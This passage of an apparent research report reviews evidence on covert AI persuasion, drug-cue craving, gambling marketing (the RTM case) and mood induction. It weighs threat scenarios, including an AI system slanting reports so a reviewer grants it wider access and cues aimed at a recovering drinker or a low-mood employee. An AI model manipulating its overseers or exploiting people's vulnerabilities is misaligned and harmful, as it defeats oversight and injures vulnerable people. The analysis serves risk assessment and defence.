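Paid participants' wish to finish quickly explains some of the difference in the posts, since people who wrote quickly followed the assistant more. But participants wrote 63% of their sentences without any help and accepted only 11.5% whole from the assistant, and the slant also appeared in the posts of people who took four to six minutes.

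Having an assistant doesn't explain the result either, because the two assistants shifted opinion in opposite directions. A more serious limitation is that participants answered the survey in the same session, so the experiment does not show how long the change lasted.

Few participants noticed the bias. Even among those who probably disagreed with the model, only 30% thought its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 10% of those who probably agreed with it.

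A larger project, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci et al., 2026), tested more divisive subjects in two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people. The topics included the death penalty, standardised testing in education and whether felons should be allowed to vote, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position. Particle's *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* puts the shift at roughly half a point on a 1-to-5 scale, an eighth of its range, and adds that people's attitudes moved even when they did not accept the suggested text.

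Jakesch and colleagues had suggested that people partly infer their opinions from what they find themselves writing, but this can't be the whole explanation if people who reject the suggestions also change their minds. *Reactive Writers* (2026) offers an explanation that fits better, in which a suggestion arrives while the writer is still deciding what to say and draws attention to one way of framing the subject. The writer then develops that framing with their own experiences and reasoning, which makes it feel like their own idea. The study was not designed to test cause and effect, so this remains a hypothesis.

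People don't always act on the opinions they give in surveys. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) measured a choice with a small real consequence. The researchers asked 2,012 frequent readers to use either a search engine or a chatbot to pick an e-book, which they would receive after the study. A fifth of the books had been randomly marked as sponsored, so a random choice would be a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

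| How readers found a book | Chose a sponsored book | Correctly identified the promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books ranked near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books listed first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

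The last column is an average score that counts readers who noticed no bias as zero.

Ranking the sponsored books higher, which is a nudge, had little effect. What the chatbot wrote about them mattered far more. Telling the chatbot to hide its intent made the steering much harder to detect but also reduced its advantage over the search engine by more than half. An attacker who needs to stay hidden would face the same trade-off.

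These effects are large, but readers were about to choose a book anyway and had little reason to resist, since many people would be happy with any of several novels. When Salvi and colleagues offered one dollar instead of the book, most readers took the dollar in every condition. A reviewer deciding whether to widen an AI system's access has rules to follow and a reason to be suspicious, so he should be harder to steer than someone choosing a novel. A slanted report would be most likely to change his decision when the request is borderline.

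### When a warning helps

The evidence on warnings is mixed. Williams-Ceci and colleagues told some participants about the assistant's bias before they wrote and others afterwards, but neither approach reduced the shift in attitudes. Williams-Ceci said in Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* that this surprised her because both had worked against misinformation.

Warnings do work against chatbots that argue. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) had 3,208 Americans talk about politics with a chatbot instructed to change their views. Some first read a short notice that language models can be prompted to persuade and may present information selectively. The notice cut the change in attitudes by 48%. Telling people which side the chatbot would take made no detectable further difference.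 *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) tested pointing out manipulative tactics to participants during the conversation. With these disclosures, beliefs moved 3.3 points towards the chatbot's goal on a 100-point scale, compared with 15.3 points without them.

The difference may arise because readers can discount a chatbot's arguments as someone else's, but have no separate speaker to distrust once they have worked a suggestion into their own writing. The experiments also used different warnings, topics and models, so confirming this would take a direct comparison. The "Sponsored" labels in the bookshop may have failed simply because knowing that somebody paid to promote a novel is little reason to stop wanting to read it.

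Giving the reviewer a standing warning that every report may be slanted would take almost no effort. The warning would probably help him most when he reads the system's case as an argument from an interested party. It might help less if he lets the same system complete his sentences as he writes up his decision.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

Most of these studies lasted minutes, while people who fear covert influence usually worry about months of small pushes. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that quietly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third used the ordinary chatbot and then had a single conversation in which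 it openly tried to persuade them.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The one open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, equivalent to 21 percentage points.

This is the best evidence so far against the idea that small hidden pushes add up to a large change. But it does not prove that a covert argument is weaker than an open one of the same length. The covert chatbot could argue only when its subject came up, and people asking for recipes or help with a spreadsheet give it few openings. The open conversation was about the policy from the start, and the researchers had arranged for people to take part. Of the five steps, the experiment tested delivery and persuasion together, so the result may be due as much to poor delivery as to weak arguments. Velez and colleagues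 similarly conclude that survey experiments that assign people to an open debate with a chatbot probably overstate the danger to democracy, since a chatbot can't force its users into one.

Delivery would be much easier in scenario A. The reviewer has to read about the access request, so a slanted report is always on topic. Scenario C is somewhere in between. The chatbot has the employee's attention every evening, but it would have to bring up her employer's files itself, and then the request would no longer be hidden.

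If open persuasion works so well, an attacker may have no use for hidden techniques. Replication Index made this argument in 2026 about AI agents that negotiate on someone's behalf, in reply to a paper by Smolinski and colleagues. *Ethical guidelines for designing, developing, and deploying AI negotiation agents* had warned that such agents could exploit unconscious priming "far more precisely" than people can. It included Bargh's walking study among its evidence without mentioning the study's failed replications. A seller can openly describe an offer as scarce or prestigious, flatter the buyer, create urgency, and choose the arguments that appeal to that particular person, and the buyer may still pay more despite seeing all of this.

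The reply is right about which techniques work. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI systems are now more persuasive than even human experts in open conversation. But the reply leaves out a good reason for an attacker to hide its motive. A buyer expects a seller to push, whereas a reviewer who realises that an AI system is lobbying him for more access may refuse and report it. Such a system would gain more by hiding its motive than by hiding its message. The shopping experiment suggests that an AI system can hide its motive, though it loses some influence by doing so.

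### What EU law prohibits

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans two practices that bear on these attacks. Paragraph 1(a) covers AI systems that use subliminal techniques "beyond a person's consciousness" or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies if the aim or effect is to materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The distortion must also lead them to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken, in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them or to others.

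Paragraph 1(b) covers systems that exploit a person's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It also requires distorted behaviour and significant harm, but the technique need not be hidden or deceptive.

The European Commission published guidelines on these bans in February 2025. Under these guidelines, a ban applies only if all the conditions in its paragraph are met, and harm can be physical, psychological or financial. Their definition of "subliminal" is broad, covering images that flash past too quickly to see as well as things that people could perceive but don't notice because they have been distracted. Ordinary persuasion and personalised advertising that does not manipulate remain legal. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Article means.

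The ban therefore depends less on whether a technique is hidden than on its effects. The chatbot that secretly promoted e-books would probably be legal under Article 5, because ending up with a second-choice novel is not significant harm, though the chatbot might break consumer law. Scenario B involves obvious harm, but whether paragraph 1(b) applies would depend on whether the operator's alcohol dependence counts as a disability. Paragraph 1(b) does not list loneliness, so a case about the employee in scenario C would probably have to rely on paragraph 1(a). Scenario A is harder still, because the reviewer himself is not harmed and a court would have to find that significant harm to somebody else was reasonably likely when he approved the request.

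Article 5 of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 February 2025, and since August 2025 companies that break it have faced fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The fines give AI companies a strong reason to test their products for manipulation, but they are unlikely to deter a criminal who is already breaking into computer networks.

Article 50 of the Act, which became applicable on 2 August 2026, requires chatbot providers to make sure users know they are dealing with an AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested whether this knowledge protects people by having 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. The chatbot moved attitudes by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without a label and by 13.1 points with a prominent "AI-generated" label, a difference that could be due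 to chance. Almost everyone already knew they were talking to a machine. When the researchers also showed people the chatbot's instructions, including the order to conceal its goal, the shift fell to 6.3 points.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest borrowing from the EU's rules on political advertising, which require an advert to name its sponsor and explain how it was targeted. They acknowledge that such a disclosure depends on the honesty of the company or campaign that writes it, and therefore argue that it should be binding and open to audit.

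## Cues that set off craving

The operator in scenario B can see the picture of a drink and may notice that he wants one. The attack relies on what he learned during years of drinking, and the evidence for that kind of learning is much stronger than the evidence that scattered words change behaviour.

### How a glass becomes a trigger

Alcohol affects a drinker's body even if he has learned nothing about it. If he usually drinks from the same kind of glass in the same armchair, he regularly encounters both just before the alcohol takes effect. After enough repetitions, the glass and armchair themselves start to make his body more aroused, trigger the release of dopamine (a chemical messenger involved in reward and learning) in his brain, and make him want a drink. Researchers call these bodily and brain responses cue reactivity. Psychologists call the learning process classical conditioning,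 which also explains why Pavlov's dogs salivated at a sound that had repeatedly come before food.

Animals learn about drugs in the same way. In laboratory experiments, cues that had accompanied a drug made animals seek and take more of it. These experiments are valuable because researchers controlled everything the animals had learned about the drug, which nobody can do with people.

Drug cues depend on a person's history more than behavioural priming, which was supposed to work on almost anyone who could read the words, after a few minutes with a puzzle. A drug cue works on people who have used the drug, often after thousands of pairings, so a picture of a cigarette should do little to someone who has never smoked. Craving is also conscious, so researchers can ask people how much they want the drug and then check whether those who want it most go on to use it. In the priming experiments,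 nobody could observe what happened between reading the words and acting. An operator can also recognise a craving as a warning and ring a friend, which he could not do about an influence he never noticed.

Brain scans support the idea of a learned response. In *Cue-Elicited Brain Activity and Treatment Outcomes in Substance Use Disorders*, Evohr, Wenzel and colleagues (2025) pooled 51 studies of nearly 1,800 people in treatment for addiction. Drug cues produced more activity than neutral ones in several regions, including the insula, which helps register the body's state. People whose insula responded less before treatment tended to do better afterwards, and the response weakened during treatment.

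But scans can't yet identify who will relapse. *Parameter Space and Potential for Biomarker Development* (2024) reviewed 415 imaging studies of drug cues published between 1998 and 2022. No measure from this research had been approved for clinical use. Of the 25 studies that used scans to predict treatment outcomes, 24 reported a significant result. Small studies of a real but modest effect should miss significance more often than that, so some nonsignificant results probably went unpublished.

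### Do cues lead to drug use?

In 2022 two researchers published a meta-analysis of whether cues and craving come before drug use, pooling 656 results from 237 studies. The studies had 51,788 participants, of whom 21,216 had a confirmed substance use disorder. About half of the studies were on nicotine and a third on alcohol. Each study first measured exposure to a cue, a response to it, or craving, and later measured drug use or relapse. The overall odds ratio was 2.05, so the odds of later use or relapse were about twice as high when the earlier measure was higher.

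| What researchers measured first | Studies | Odds ratio for later use | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure to drug cues instead of neutral ones | 34 | 2.28 | Experimental |
| Bodily or brain response to a cue | 25 | 2.15 | Predictive |
| Craving in response to a cue | 58 | 3.01 | Predictive |
| Craving reported without a cue | 166 | 2.16 | Predictive |

Only the figure for cue exposure comes from experiments, in which researchers either randomly assigned people to see drug cues or neutral ones, or showed the same people both. This figure matters most to an attacker, because showing someone a cue is what an attacker can do.

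The odds ratio of 3.01 for cue-induced craving is larger but is weaker evidence of cause. People who are more dependent tend to crave more and use more, so craving would predict use even if it didn't cause it. Experimenters can provoke craving, but they can't set its level while holding everything else constant. The meta-analysis describes the odds as tripling with each one-unit increase in craving, but the studies used different scales, so a unit doesn't correspond to a point on any particular questionnaire. The equivalent correlation is about 0.3.

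The type of cue matters because an attacker who works through a screen cannot put a real bottle on the operator's desk.

| Type of cue | Studies | Participants | Odds ratio | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 18 | 1,022 | 3.42 | 2.51 to 4.66 |
| Real objects, such as a cigarette | 53 | 9,167 | 2.59 | 2.25 to 2.98 |
| Imagined scenes | 4 | 693 | 1.67 | 1.04 to 2.67 |
| Films and other media | 10 | 4,959 | 1.35 | 1.02 to 1.80 |

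These figures combine the experiments with the purely predictive studies, so the 3.42 for photographs partly reflects how well a person's reaction to them predicts later use. It does not show that seeing a photograph more than triples the odds of a relapse. The studies of photographs were also small, with an average of 57 participants compared with about 500 in the studies of films and other media, and small studies are the most vulnerable to publication bias. The gap between photographs and real objects could be due to chance.

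The figures show that a cue can matter without being physically present, so delivery through a screen is possible. It is harder to say how strong the effect would be in scenario B. What the operator would see while scrolling is probably closer to a film in which people drink than to a photograph an experimenter has asked him to study, and media cues have the lowest odds ratio in the table.

Other comparisons in the meta-analysis also suggest a smaller effect in his case. The odds ratio was 2.56 for the amount of a drug people used, but 1.72 for relapse among people who had stopped. It was 2.18 when both measurements took place in a laboratory and 1.47 when both came from everyday life. The 1.47 may be too low, because many of those studies relied on people's memories. The odds ratio was 2.05 in studies that questioned people repeatedly during their ordinary days.

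### How much publication bias could explain

The two researchers checked for missing studies with a method called trim-and-fill, which relies on the assumption that small studies should scatter evenly around the true effect. If there are too few low results, the method adds mirror images of the high ones and recalculates the average. Here it added 114 imaginary studies, and the overall odds ratio fell from 2.05 to 1.31, with a plausible range of 1.25 to 1.38.

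The researchers gave this correction little weight because trim-and-fill is unreliable when true effects differ widely between studies, as they do here. Small studies may find larger effects for legitimate reasons, such as recruiting people who are more dependent. The researchers also calculated that it would take 180,092 unpublished null studies to make the overall association statistically insignificant. This is only limited reassurance, because it concerns whether an association exists, and an attacker, or someone trying to assess one, needs to know how large it is.

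The true average odds ratio across all the measures is probably between 1.31 and 2.05. By the usual conversion, an odds ratio of 1.31 is an effect size of about d = 0.15, and the 2.28 for cue exposure is about d = 0.45. The effects of drug cues recur across several drugs, many laboratories and more than one species. Behavioural priming lacks that support because its effect disappeared when independent teams tested it, although the average that Mac Giolla and colleagues found in priming replications was also close to 0.15.

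The results also vary less in direction than those for priming. In the meta-analysis, the expected range for the odds ratio in a new study was 1.21 to 3.44, before any correction for bias. The equivalent range for priming included effects in the wrong direction.

### From odds to risk

What these odds ratios mean for the operator depends on how likely he was to drink anyway. If p is his risk without the cue and OR is the odds ratio, then:

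risk with the cue = (OR × p) / (1 − p + OR × p)

For example, an odds ratio of 2.28 would raise a 10% risk to about 20%. The corrected odds ratio of 1.31 would raise it only to about 13%.

| Risk without the cue | Risk with an odds ratio of 1.31 | Risk with an odds ratio of 2.28 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.26% | 0.45% |
| 1% | 1.3% | 2.3% |
| 10% | 13% | 20% |
| 50% | 57% | 70% |

These conversions are only a rough guide. Many of the experiments measured how soon or how much people smoked or drank, and the meta-analysis translated those results into odds ratios. Using those ratios to estimate an abstinent man's chance of relapse assumes that cues affect relapse as much as they affected smoking and drinking in the experiments.

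The top row is closest to an ordinary day in scenario B. Evohr and colleagues put relapse rates after treatment at 40% to 60%. If the operator has a 50% chance of relapsing over the next year, spread evenly across the days, his risk on any one day is about 0.2%. A cue with an odds ratio of 2.28 would raise that to less than 0.5%, so an attacker who needs him to drink on a particular day would almost certainly fail.

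Cues could be more useful to an attacker who only wants to hurt the operator. If the same cue had the same effect every day, his risk over the year would rise from 50% to about 80%, or to about 60% with the corrected odds ratio. These numbers are not a forecast, because the effect might fade or grow with repetition, and we can't tell which from a single laboratory session. But they illustrate how cues could seriously harm the operator over a year while giving an attacker almost no control over what the operator does on a given day.

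The risk is higher early in recovery, and on some evenings a man who has never felt safe from alcohol may be close to drinking before he sees any cue. If his starting risk is 50%, an odds ratio of 2.28 adds about 20 percentage points. An attacker who could recognise such an evening would therefore be much more likely to succeed, especially with a cue that meant more to the operator than a stock photograph of whisky.

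### Photographs from a smoker's own life

Most experiments show everyone the same cues, so they may underestimate how much craving a well-chosen cue can cause. Cynthia Conklin, a psychologist at the University of Pittsburgh, has instead shown individual smokers pictures of the places where they smoke and the people they smoke with. In her group's earlier work, these pictures could produce cravings as strong as those set off by a cigarette or a lighter, even with no cigarette in sight.

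Conklin, Coffman and colleagues (2022), in *Smokers’ Self-Report and Behavioral Reactivity to Combined Personal Smoking Cues*, combined all of these in a pilot study of 15 daily smokers. Each smoker described in an interview where and with whom they smoked, then borrowed a camera for a week. They photographed four places where they smoked and four where they did not, as well as four people they smoked with and four they did not.

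In the laboratory, pictures of the places filled a wall, and a familiar face appeared on a monitor beside it. On some days the smokers saw their smoking places and companions, with a cigarette of their usual brand on a table next to them. On other days they saw the nonsmoking places and people, with a pencil and notepad in place of the cigarette. After rating their craving, they had 12 minutes to smoke as much as they liked while the pictures continued.

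The smoking cues produced more craving (d = 0.88). The smokers also lit a cigarette sooner and inhaled more smoke (d = 0.60 for each). These effects are large compared with most in the priming replications, and two of the three are changes in behaviour rather than in self-reported feelings.

Going without cigarettes had an even larger effect. Each smoker completed both kinds of session twice, once after 12 hours without smoking and once just after a cigarette. Abstaining raised craving (d = 1.74) and made people light up sooner (d = 2.06). It did not make them noticeably more sensitive to the cues. But when smokers had abstained, those who craved more after seeing the smoking cues lit up sooner. Conklin and colleagues found no clear link between craving and smoking when the smokers had just had a cigarette. With 15 people, these correlations are very uncertain, but they suggest that a cue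 matters most when someone is already close to using.

The pilot did not measure how much the personal pictures added, because it compared smoking cues with nonsmoking cues and both sets came from the smoker's own life. Conklin and colleagues rely for that on their earlier study, which found that personal cues worked better than standard ones. That finding supports the idea behind scenario B, that the right cue for one person is stronger than a generic one, but it comes from the same research group.

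Few other studies have directly compared personal cues with standard ones. *Cocaine Cues Used in Experimental Research* (Brobbin, Lowry and colleagues, 2025), a review of 235 studies, noted how few publications had done so in treatment. Only 33 of the studies included an example of the cues they used, so it is hard to work out why some cues are stronger than others.

The pilot also made smoking unusually easy. The participants had not been trying to quit, so they had little reason to resist. Their cigarettes were within reach, and an on-screen message told them they could smoke. The experiment measured how quickly and heavily regular smokers smoked, which is very different from whether someone who has stopped will start again. The operator, by contrast, has spent months avoiding alcohol and would have to go and get some.

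Conklin and colleagues also had the full cooperation of the people they studied. The smokers named their own triggers and took the photographs, and everyone in the pictures signed a consent form. An attacker would have to infer the same information from data and would have no easy way to check it.

### What else decides whether someone uses

Many people feel a craving and do not act on it. Even if a cue doubled the operator's risk from 10% to 20%, he would still stay sober four times out of five. A correlation of 0.3 between craving and later use means differences in craving account for only about 9% of the variation in use. The rest comes from factors such as withdrawal, stress, drug availability, who else is present, and measurement error.

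Some researchers also doubt that craving is the main route to drug use. On one view, long use turns an action into a habit, so a smoker may light up while thinking about something else. The strong results for cue-induced craving suggest that craving matters, but some relapses may still involve little of it. This makes scenario B only slightly less worrying, because a cue could set off a habit too.

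A better objection is that the operator already lives among cues, since he walks past pubs, sees alcohol in supermarkets and watches films in which people drink. Experiments compare a drug cue with a neutral one, but the attacker's images would be added to everything he already sees. If he has stayed sober for months in a city full of bars, a few more pictures may change little. The exception would be a cue he has avoided, such as a photograph of the friend he always drank with. Treatment programmes often advise people to stay away from the "people, places, and things" connected with their drug use. They also teach people how to cope with cravings, and brief training in this has reduced drug use in experiments.

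Repeated exposure could even help the operator. When a cue keeps appearing and the drug does not follow, the learned response tends to weaken, which is called extinction. Cue exposure therapy is meant to produce this effect by showing patients drug cues in a controlled setting where they cannot use the drug. An attacker who filled the operator's screen with pictures of whisky for months might have a similar effect, though without the controlled setting.

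It would be unwise to rely on repeated exposure to weaken the craving. Brobbin and colleagues report that earlier meta-analyses found cue exposure therapy to have limited efficacy for addiction. This is likely because extinction is tied to its setting. A patient may stop reacting to a bottle of beer in a clinic and still react to one in his kitchen. For extinction to carry over, exposure probably has to take place in many settings. Pictures on a phone would reach the operator in many settings, but without a therapist or anything to stop him from drinking, and drinking would strengthen the association again.

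### Food and gambling

Cue reactivity is an ordinary feature of learning and is not peculiar to addiction, because people also learn to respond to cues for rewards other than drugs. An earlier meta-analysis of food studies, by the same team as the 2022 one, found that people who reacted more strongly to food cues, or craved food more, tended to eat more and gain more weight. Food cues would be of little use, though, to an attacker who wants an operator to miss a shift.

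Gambling is more relevant, because a gambler can see a cue on their phone, feel the urge and place a bet there within seconds. Gambling companies also have a lawful commercial reason to learn which offers each customer responds to, and a long-running English lawsuit has revealed how one of them did it.

### The case of RTM

The claimant, anonymised by the courts as RTM, gambled compulsively with Sky Betting and Gaming in 2017 and 2018. According to UK Human Rights Blog's *Gambling with Consent* (2025), he received an average of about two marketing emails a day. He argued that the company had unlawfully used his personal data to profile him and target its marketing, and that this had led him to gamble and lose more than he otherwise would have. The company denied wrongdoing and said he had consented.

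According to passages from the High Court's ruling quoted in Computer Weekly's *High Court*, the company kept around 500 pieces of behavioural data on each customer it tracked and updated them continuously. Its marketing team used customers' responses to past campaigns to shape later ones, which the judge described as something of a continuous feedback loop. The company's witnesses accepted that some of its most attractive "high-value" customers might also be those most at risk of harm.

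On 23 January 2025, Mrs Justice Collins Rice ruled in RTM's favour. She found that he had clicked through the consent screens without thinking about them, and that his gambling problem had impaired his ability to make a free choice about the marketing. She held that the company's use of his data was unlawful because he had not validly consented.

The Court of Appeal overturned that decision on 21 April 2026. It held in *RTM v Bonne Terre Limited & Anor* (2026) that consent depends on what a person does, such as ticking a box, and on whether the circumstances make that act free, specific, informed and unambiguous. RTM's state of mind and any vulnerability are not relevant to whether he consented. The court also found no evidence that the company had used cookies to personalise the emails he complained about. The company had built its profiles mainly from his transactions.

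The appeal judges set aside the ruling and said the case had to go back to the High Court, but left open which issues should return. RTM's claim that the company used his data unfairly is still undecided. *Court of Appeal overturns landmark data protection ruling against Sky Betting*, an analysis by the law firm CMS, says a customer's vulnerability could still matter to that claim, for instance if the company knew or should have known about it. On 28 September 2026, the UK Supreme Court gave RTM permission to appeal on some of his grounds (*Hestview Limited and another (Respondents) v RTM (Appellant)*, 2026).

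No court has decided whether the marketing made RTM gamble more. The High Court treated whether the company broke the law and what loss it caused as separate questions, and ruled only on the first. So neither the ruling for RTM nor its reversal is evidence of how strong the cues were.

The known facts don't settle it either. He opened his account in April 2017, and the emails began on 28 July, two days after the company recorded that he had opted in. Comparing his betting before and after that date could mislead, because the Court of Appeal thought he had most likely ticked a box to ask for the emails, and a man whose gambling is getting worse may be more likely to do that. The trial judge accepted that he wanted the marketing and perhaps even craved it. Craving may therefore have led him to ask for the emails, and the emails may also have set off craving. A company could separate the two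 effects by withholding emails from a random group of customers and comparing their betting with that of the other customers.

Another gambling case shows how hard it is to prove causation in court. Lee Gibson lost more than £1.4 million on Betfair's betting exchange between 2009 and 2019 and argued that the company should have refused his bets. According to the Court of Appeal's *Lee Paul Gibson v TSE Malta LP (t/a Betfair)* (2025), the trial judge was not satisfied that Betfair had caused the loss, because Gibson would have gambled just as much elsewhere. Gibson's complaint was not about marketing, but RTM could face a similar argument because he too had used other gambling sites, according to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *RTM (Respondent/Claimant) v Bonne Terre Limited and another (Appellants/Defendants)* (2026).

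RTM's case is better evidence for the earlier steps of an attack. A company sent personalised gambling offers to a man with a gambling problem, day after day, through ordinary commercial channels. It did not need to know that he was addicted, because the behaviour that made him valuable to its marketing team was also a symptom of his addiction. The company had a system for stopping marketing to high-risk customers, but RTM never triggered it. The judge found that the system's financial thresholds were too high for a man of his modest means to reach, even when he was gambling all the money he could get.

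## Low mood, stress and reminders of trauma

The employee in scenario C has no addiction for an attacker to exploit, but she has felt low for a long time. Making her feel worse might wear down her resistance or, if she has been depressed before, make her ill again. Psychologists have been changing people's moods in laboratories for more than fifty years, and they do it reliably. But the moods usually fade soon afterwards, and their effects on decisions are harder to predict.

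### Changing a mood in the laboratory

A mood induction is a laboratory procedure that shifts someone's mood for a short time. The experimenter may show a sad film clip, play music, or ask people to recall an event from their own lives. In the Velten procedure, participants read statements about themselves that become steadily gloomier or more cheerful. *Emotions and decisions in the real world* describes another method, in which experimenters arrange for people to succeed or fail at a task.

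*The manipulation of affect* (Joseph, Chan and colleagues, 2020) pooled 874 samples with 53,509 participants and found an average effect of 1.32 standard deviations. If two groups differ by that much, a random person from the group that received the mood induction will report more of the intended feeling than a random person from the other group about 82% of the time. *Inducing Positive Affect and Orientations to Happiness* (Mageras, McGinn and Quigley, 2026) breaks down those results.

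| Type of induction | Average effect, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Negative moods, all methods | 1.59 |
| Positive moods, all methods | 0.91 |
| Positive moods, using film clips, recalled memories or facial expressions | Above 0.90 |
| Positive moods, using jokes, or music without instructions | Below 0.50 |

Even the weaker methods had much larger effects than the primes in the big replications. However, the most effective method overall was a film clip with an explicit instruction to feel the emotion, and an attacker could hardly give the employee that instruction.

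The scenarios may overstate how much it helps to know the person. Joseph and colleagues found that standard materials worked better on average than personal ones. Mageras and colleagues tested personalisation directly. They showed 166 people online a film clip that either matched or did not match what usually makes them happy, such as pleasure or a sense of meaning. Happiness rose modestly (d = 0.43), and matching made no difference. This is only weak evidence against individual triggers, because a general preference for meaning over pleasure is much cruder than a personal history, and because the study tried to raise people's mood rather than lower it.

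A painful memory is more personal than a film clip. *Emotional impact of using different sensory modalities for autobiographical activation* (2025) reviews experiments in which people recalled memories. In one experiment, recalling a sad event increased sadness more than music combined with guided imagery did, but in another, recalling an unhappy event reduced negative feelings. Participants chose the memory themselves in nearly all of the reviewed experiments.

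Induced moods also fade. Kuijsters, Redi and colleagues (2016), in *Inducing Sadness and Anxiousness through Visual Media*, showed sad material to 15 people and frightening material to another 15, then asked them to rate their mood every two minutes for eight minutes. Moods recovered quickly at first, then more slowly. In the frightened group, the effect of a slideshow was no longer clear after four minutes, but people still felt worse eight minutes after a ten-minute film clip. Ratings stopped at that point, so the study does not show how long the mood lasted. In some earlier experiments the mood had gone after a ten-minute wait or an unrelated task, while in others it lasted through the task.

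Work may end an induced mood sooner. *The Influence of Affective State on Subjective-Report Measurements* describes an experiment with full-time employees in which a task that occupied working memory brought their mood back to normal between inductions. The employee in scenario C is alone with the chatbot in the evening, with less to distract her, and the chatbot could renew the mood every night. Single-session experiments cannot show whether this repetition would lower her mood further or whether she would get used to it.

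Some of the measured effect comes from participants guessing what the experimenter wants to hear. *Relative effectiveness and validity of mood induction procedures* (Westermann, Spies and colleagues, 1996) pooled 250 effects and found smaller ones in studies that controlled for this. A more recent review, *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics*, covered experiments on many topics that told participants what the researchers expected. Telling them this shifted their answers towards the hypothesis by 0.21 standard deviations on average, but the expected range for a new study ran from −0.46 to 0.89. A shift of 0.21 would account for a small part of the 1.59 for negative moods, while 0.89 would account for more than half.

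Guessing is unlikely to explain everything. Finegan and Seligman, in *In defense of the Velten mood introduction procedure*, gave some people neutral statements and told them to feel good or bad. This instruction alone had no effect, whereas the procedure's real statements did. Moulds, Meyer and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring effects of response biases in affect induction procedures*, also concluded that reported moods are partly genuine, although facial-expression software detected no effect. That software is known to be poor at detecting negative feelings, so its result is weak evidence either way.

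### People who have been depressed

A brief sad mood may be more dangerous for someone who has recovered from depression. According to the cognitive theory of depression, beliefs such as "I'm worthless" can lie dormant after recovery until sadness revives them. Psychologists call this revival cognitive reactivity. In *Altered Gamma-Band Activity as a Potential Biomarker for the Recurrence of Major Depressive Disorder*, 18 people who had recovered from depression showed more cognitive reactivity than 33 healthy people after researchers induced a negative mood.

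Segal, Kennedy and colleagues (2006), in *Cognitive Reactivity to Sad Mood Provocation and the Prediction of Depressive Relapse*, tested whether the way patients' thinking reacts to a sad mood predicts who relapses into depression. They treated depressed outpatients in Toronto with antidepressants or cognitive behaviour therapy, then tried to induce a sad mood in 99 of those who recovered. Each patient listened to slowed-down orchestral music for ten minutes while trying to recall a sad time, and filled in a questionnaire about dysfunctional attitudes before and afterwards. The researchers followed the patients for the next 18 months.

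| Change in dysfunctional attitudes after the sad mood | Patients | Relapsed within 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| Rose by 8 points or more | 29 | 69% |
| Changed by less than 8 points | 37 | 30% |
| Fell by 8 points or more | 33 | 32% |

The gap between 69% and about 30% is probably too large, because Segal and colleagues chose the 8-point cut-off after comparing the patients who relapsed with those who did not. A cut-off chosen this way usually works less well on new patients. In their other analysis, which did not need a cut-off, they found that a rise of about 16 points went with a 42% higher rate of relapse, after allowing for treatment and the number of past episodes.

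The patients who later relapsed did not become noticeably sadder during the music than the others did. So even an attacker who could measure the employee's sadness perfectly might not know whether she was in danger.

Later studies contradict the Toronto findings. Jarrett and colleagues reported in 2012 that cognitive reactivity did not predict relapse in more than 200 patients who had responded to cognitive therapy. *Mood Reactivity Rather than Cognitive Reactivity Is Predictive of Depressive Relapse* (van Rijsbergen, Bockting and Burger, 2013) followed 187 people with recurrent depression for five and a half years. The change in mood predicted relapse and the change in beliefs did not, which is the reverse of the Toronto pattern. In both studies, dysfunctional beliefs predicted relapse when measured without first inducing a sad mood.

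In *Cognitive reactivity compared to other risk factors*, Solis, Carlier and colleagues (2025) studied a much larger sample of 1,734 Dutch adults. They used a questionnaire about how people think when they feel low, rather than inducing a mood. Over nine years, higher scores predicted a first episode of depression, even after adjusting for neuroticism and mild existing symptoms. Each extra point went with a rate about 3% higher, so a typical difference between two people would mean a rate about 50% higher. Among people who had already been depressed, scores did not clearly predict another episode after the same adjustments.

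So a history of depression is a better warning sign than any measured reaction to sadness. The number of past episodes was a strong predictor in the studies by Segal and colleagues and by Solis and colleagues. An attacker might find that number in medical records or private messages.

None of these studies shows that making people sad causes relapse. In Toronto, 42 of the 99 patients relapsed, but all 99 had listened to the music, so there was no comparison group of patients who hadn't. The mood induction worked like a cardiac stress test, which can identify a patient at risk of a heart attack without implying that the treadmill will cause one.

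### Reminders of trauma

Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) comes closest to the popular idea of a trigger. People with PTSD relive a terrible event, and reminders of it can cause intense distress.

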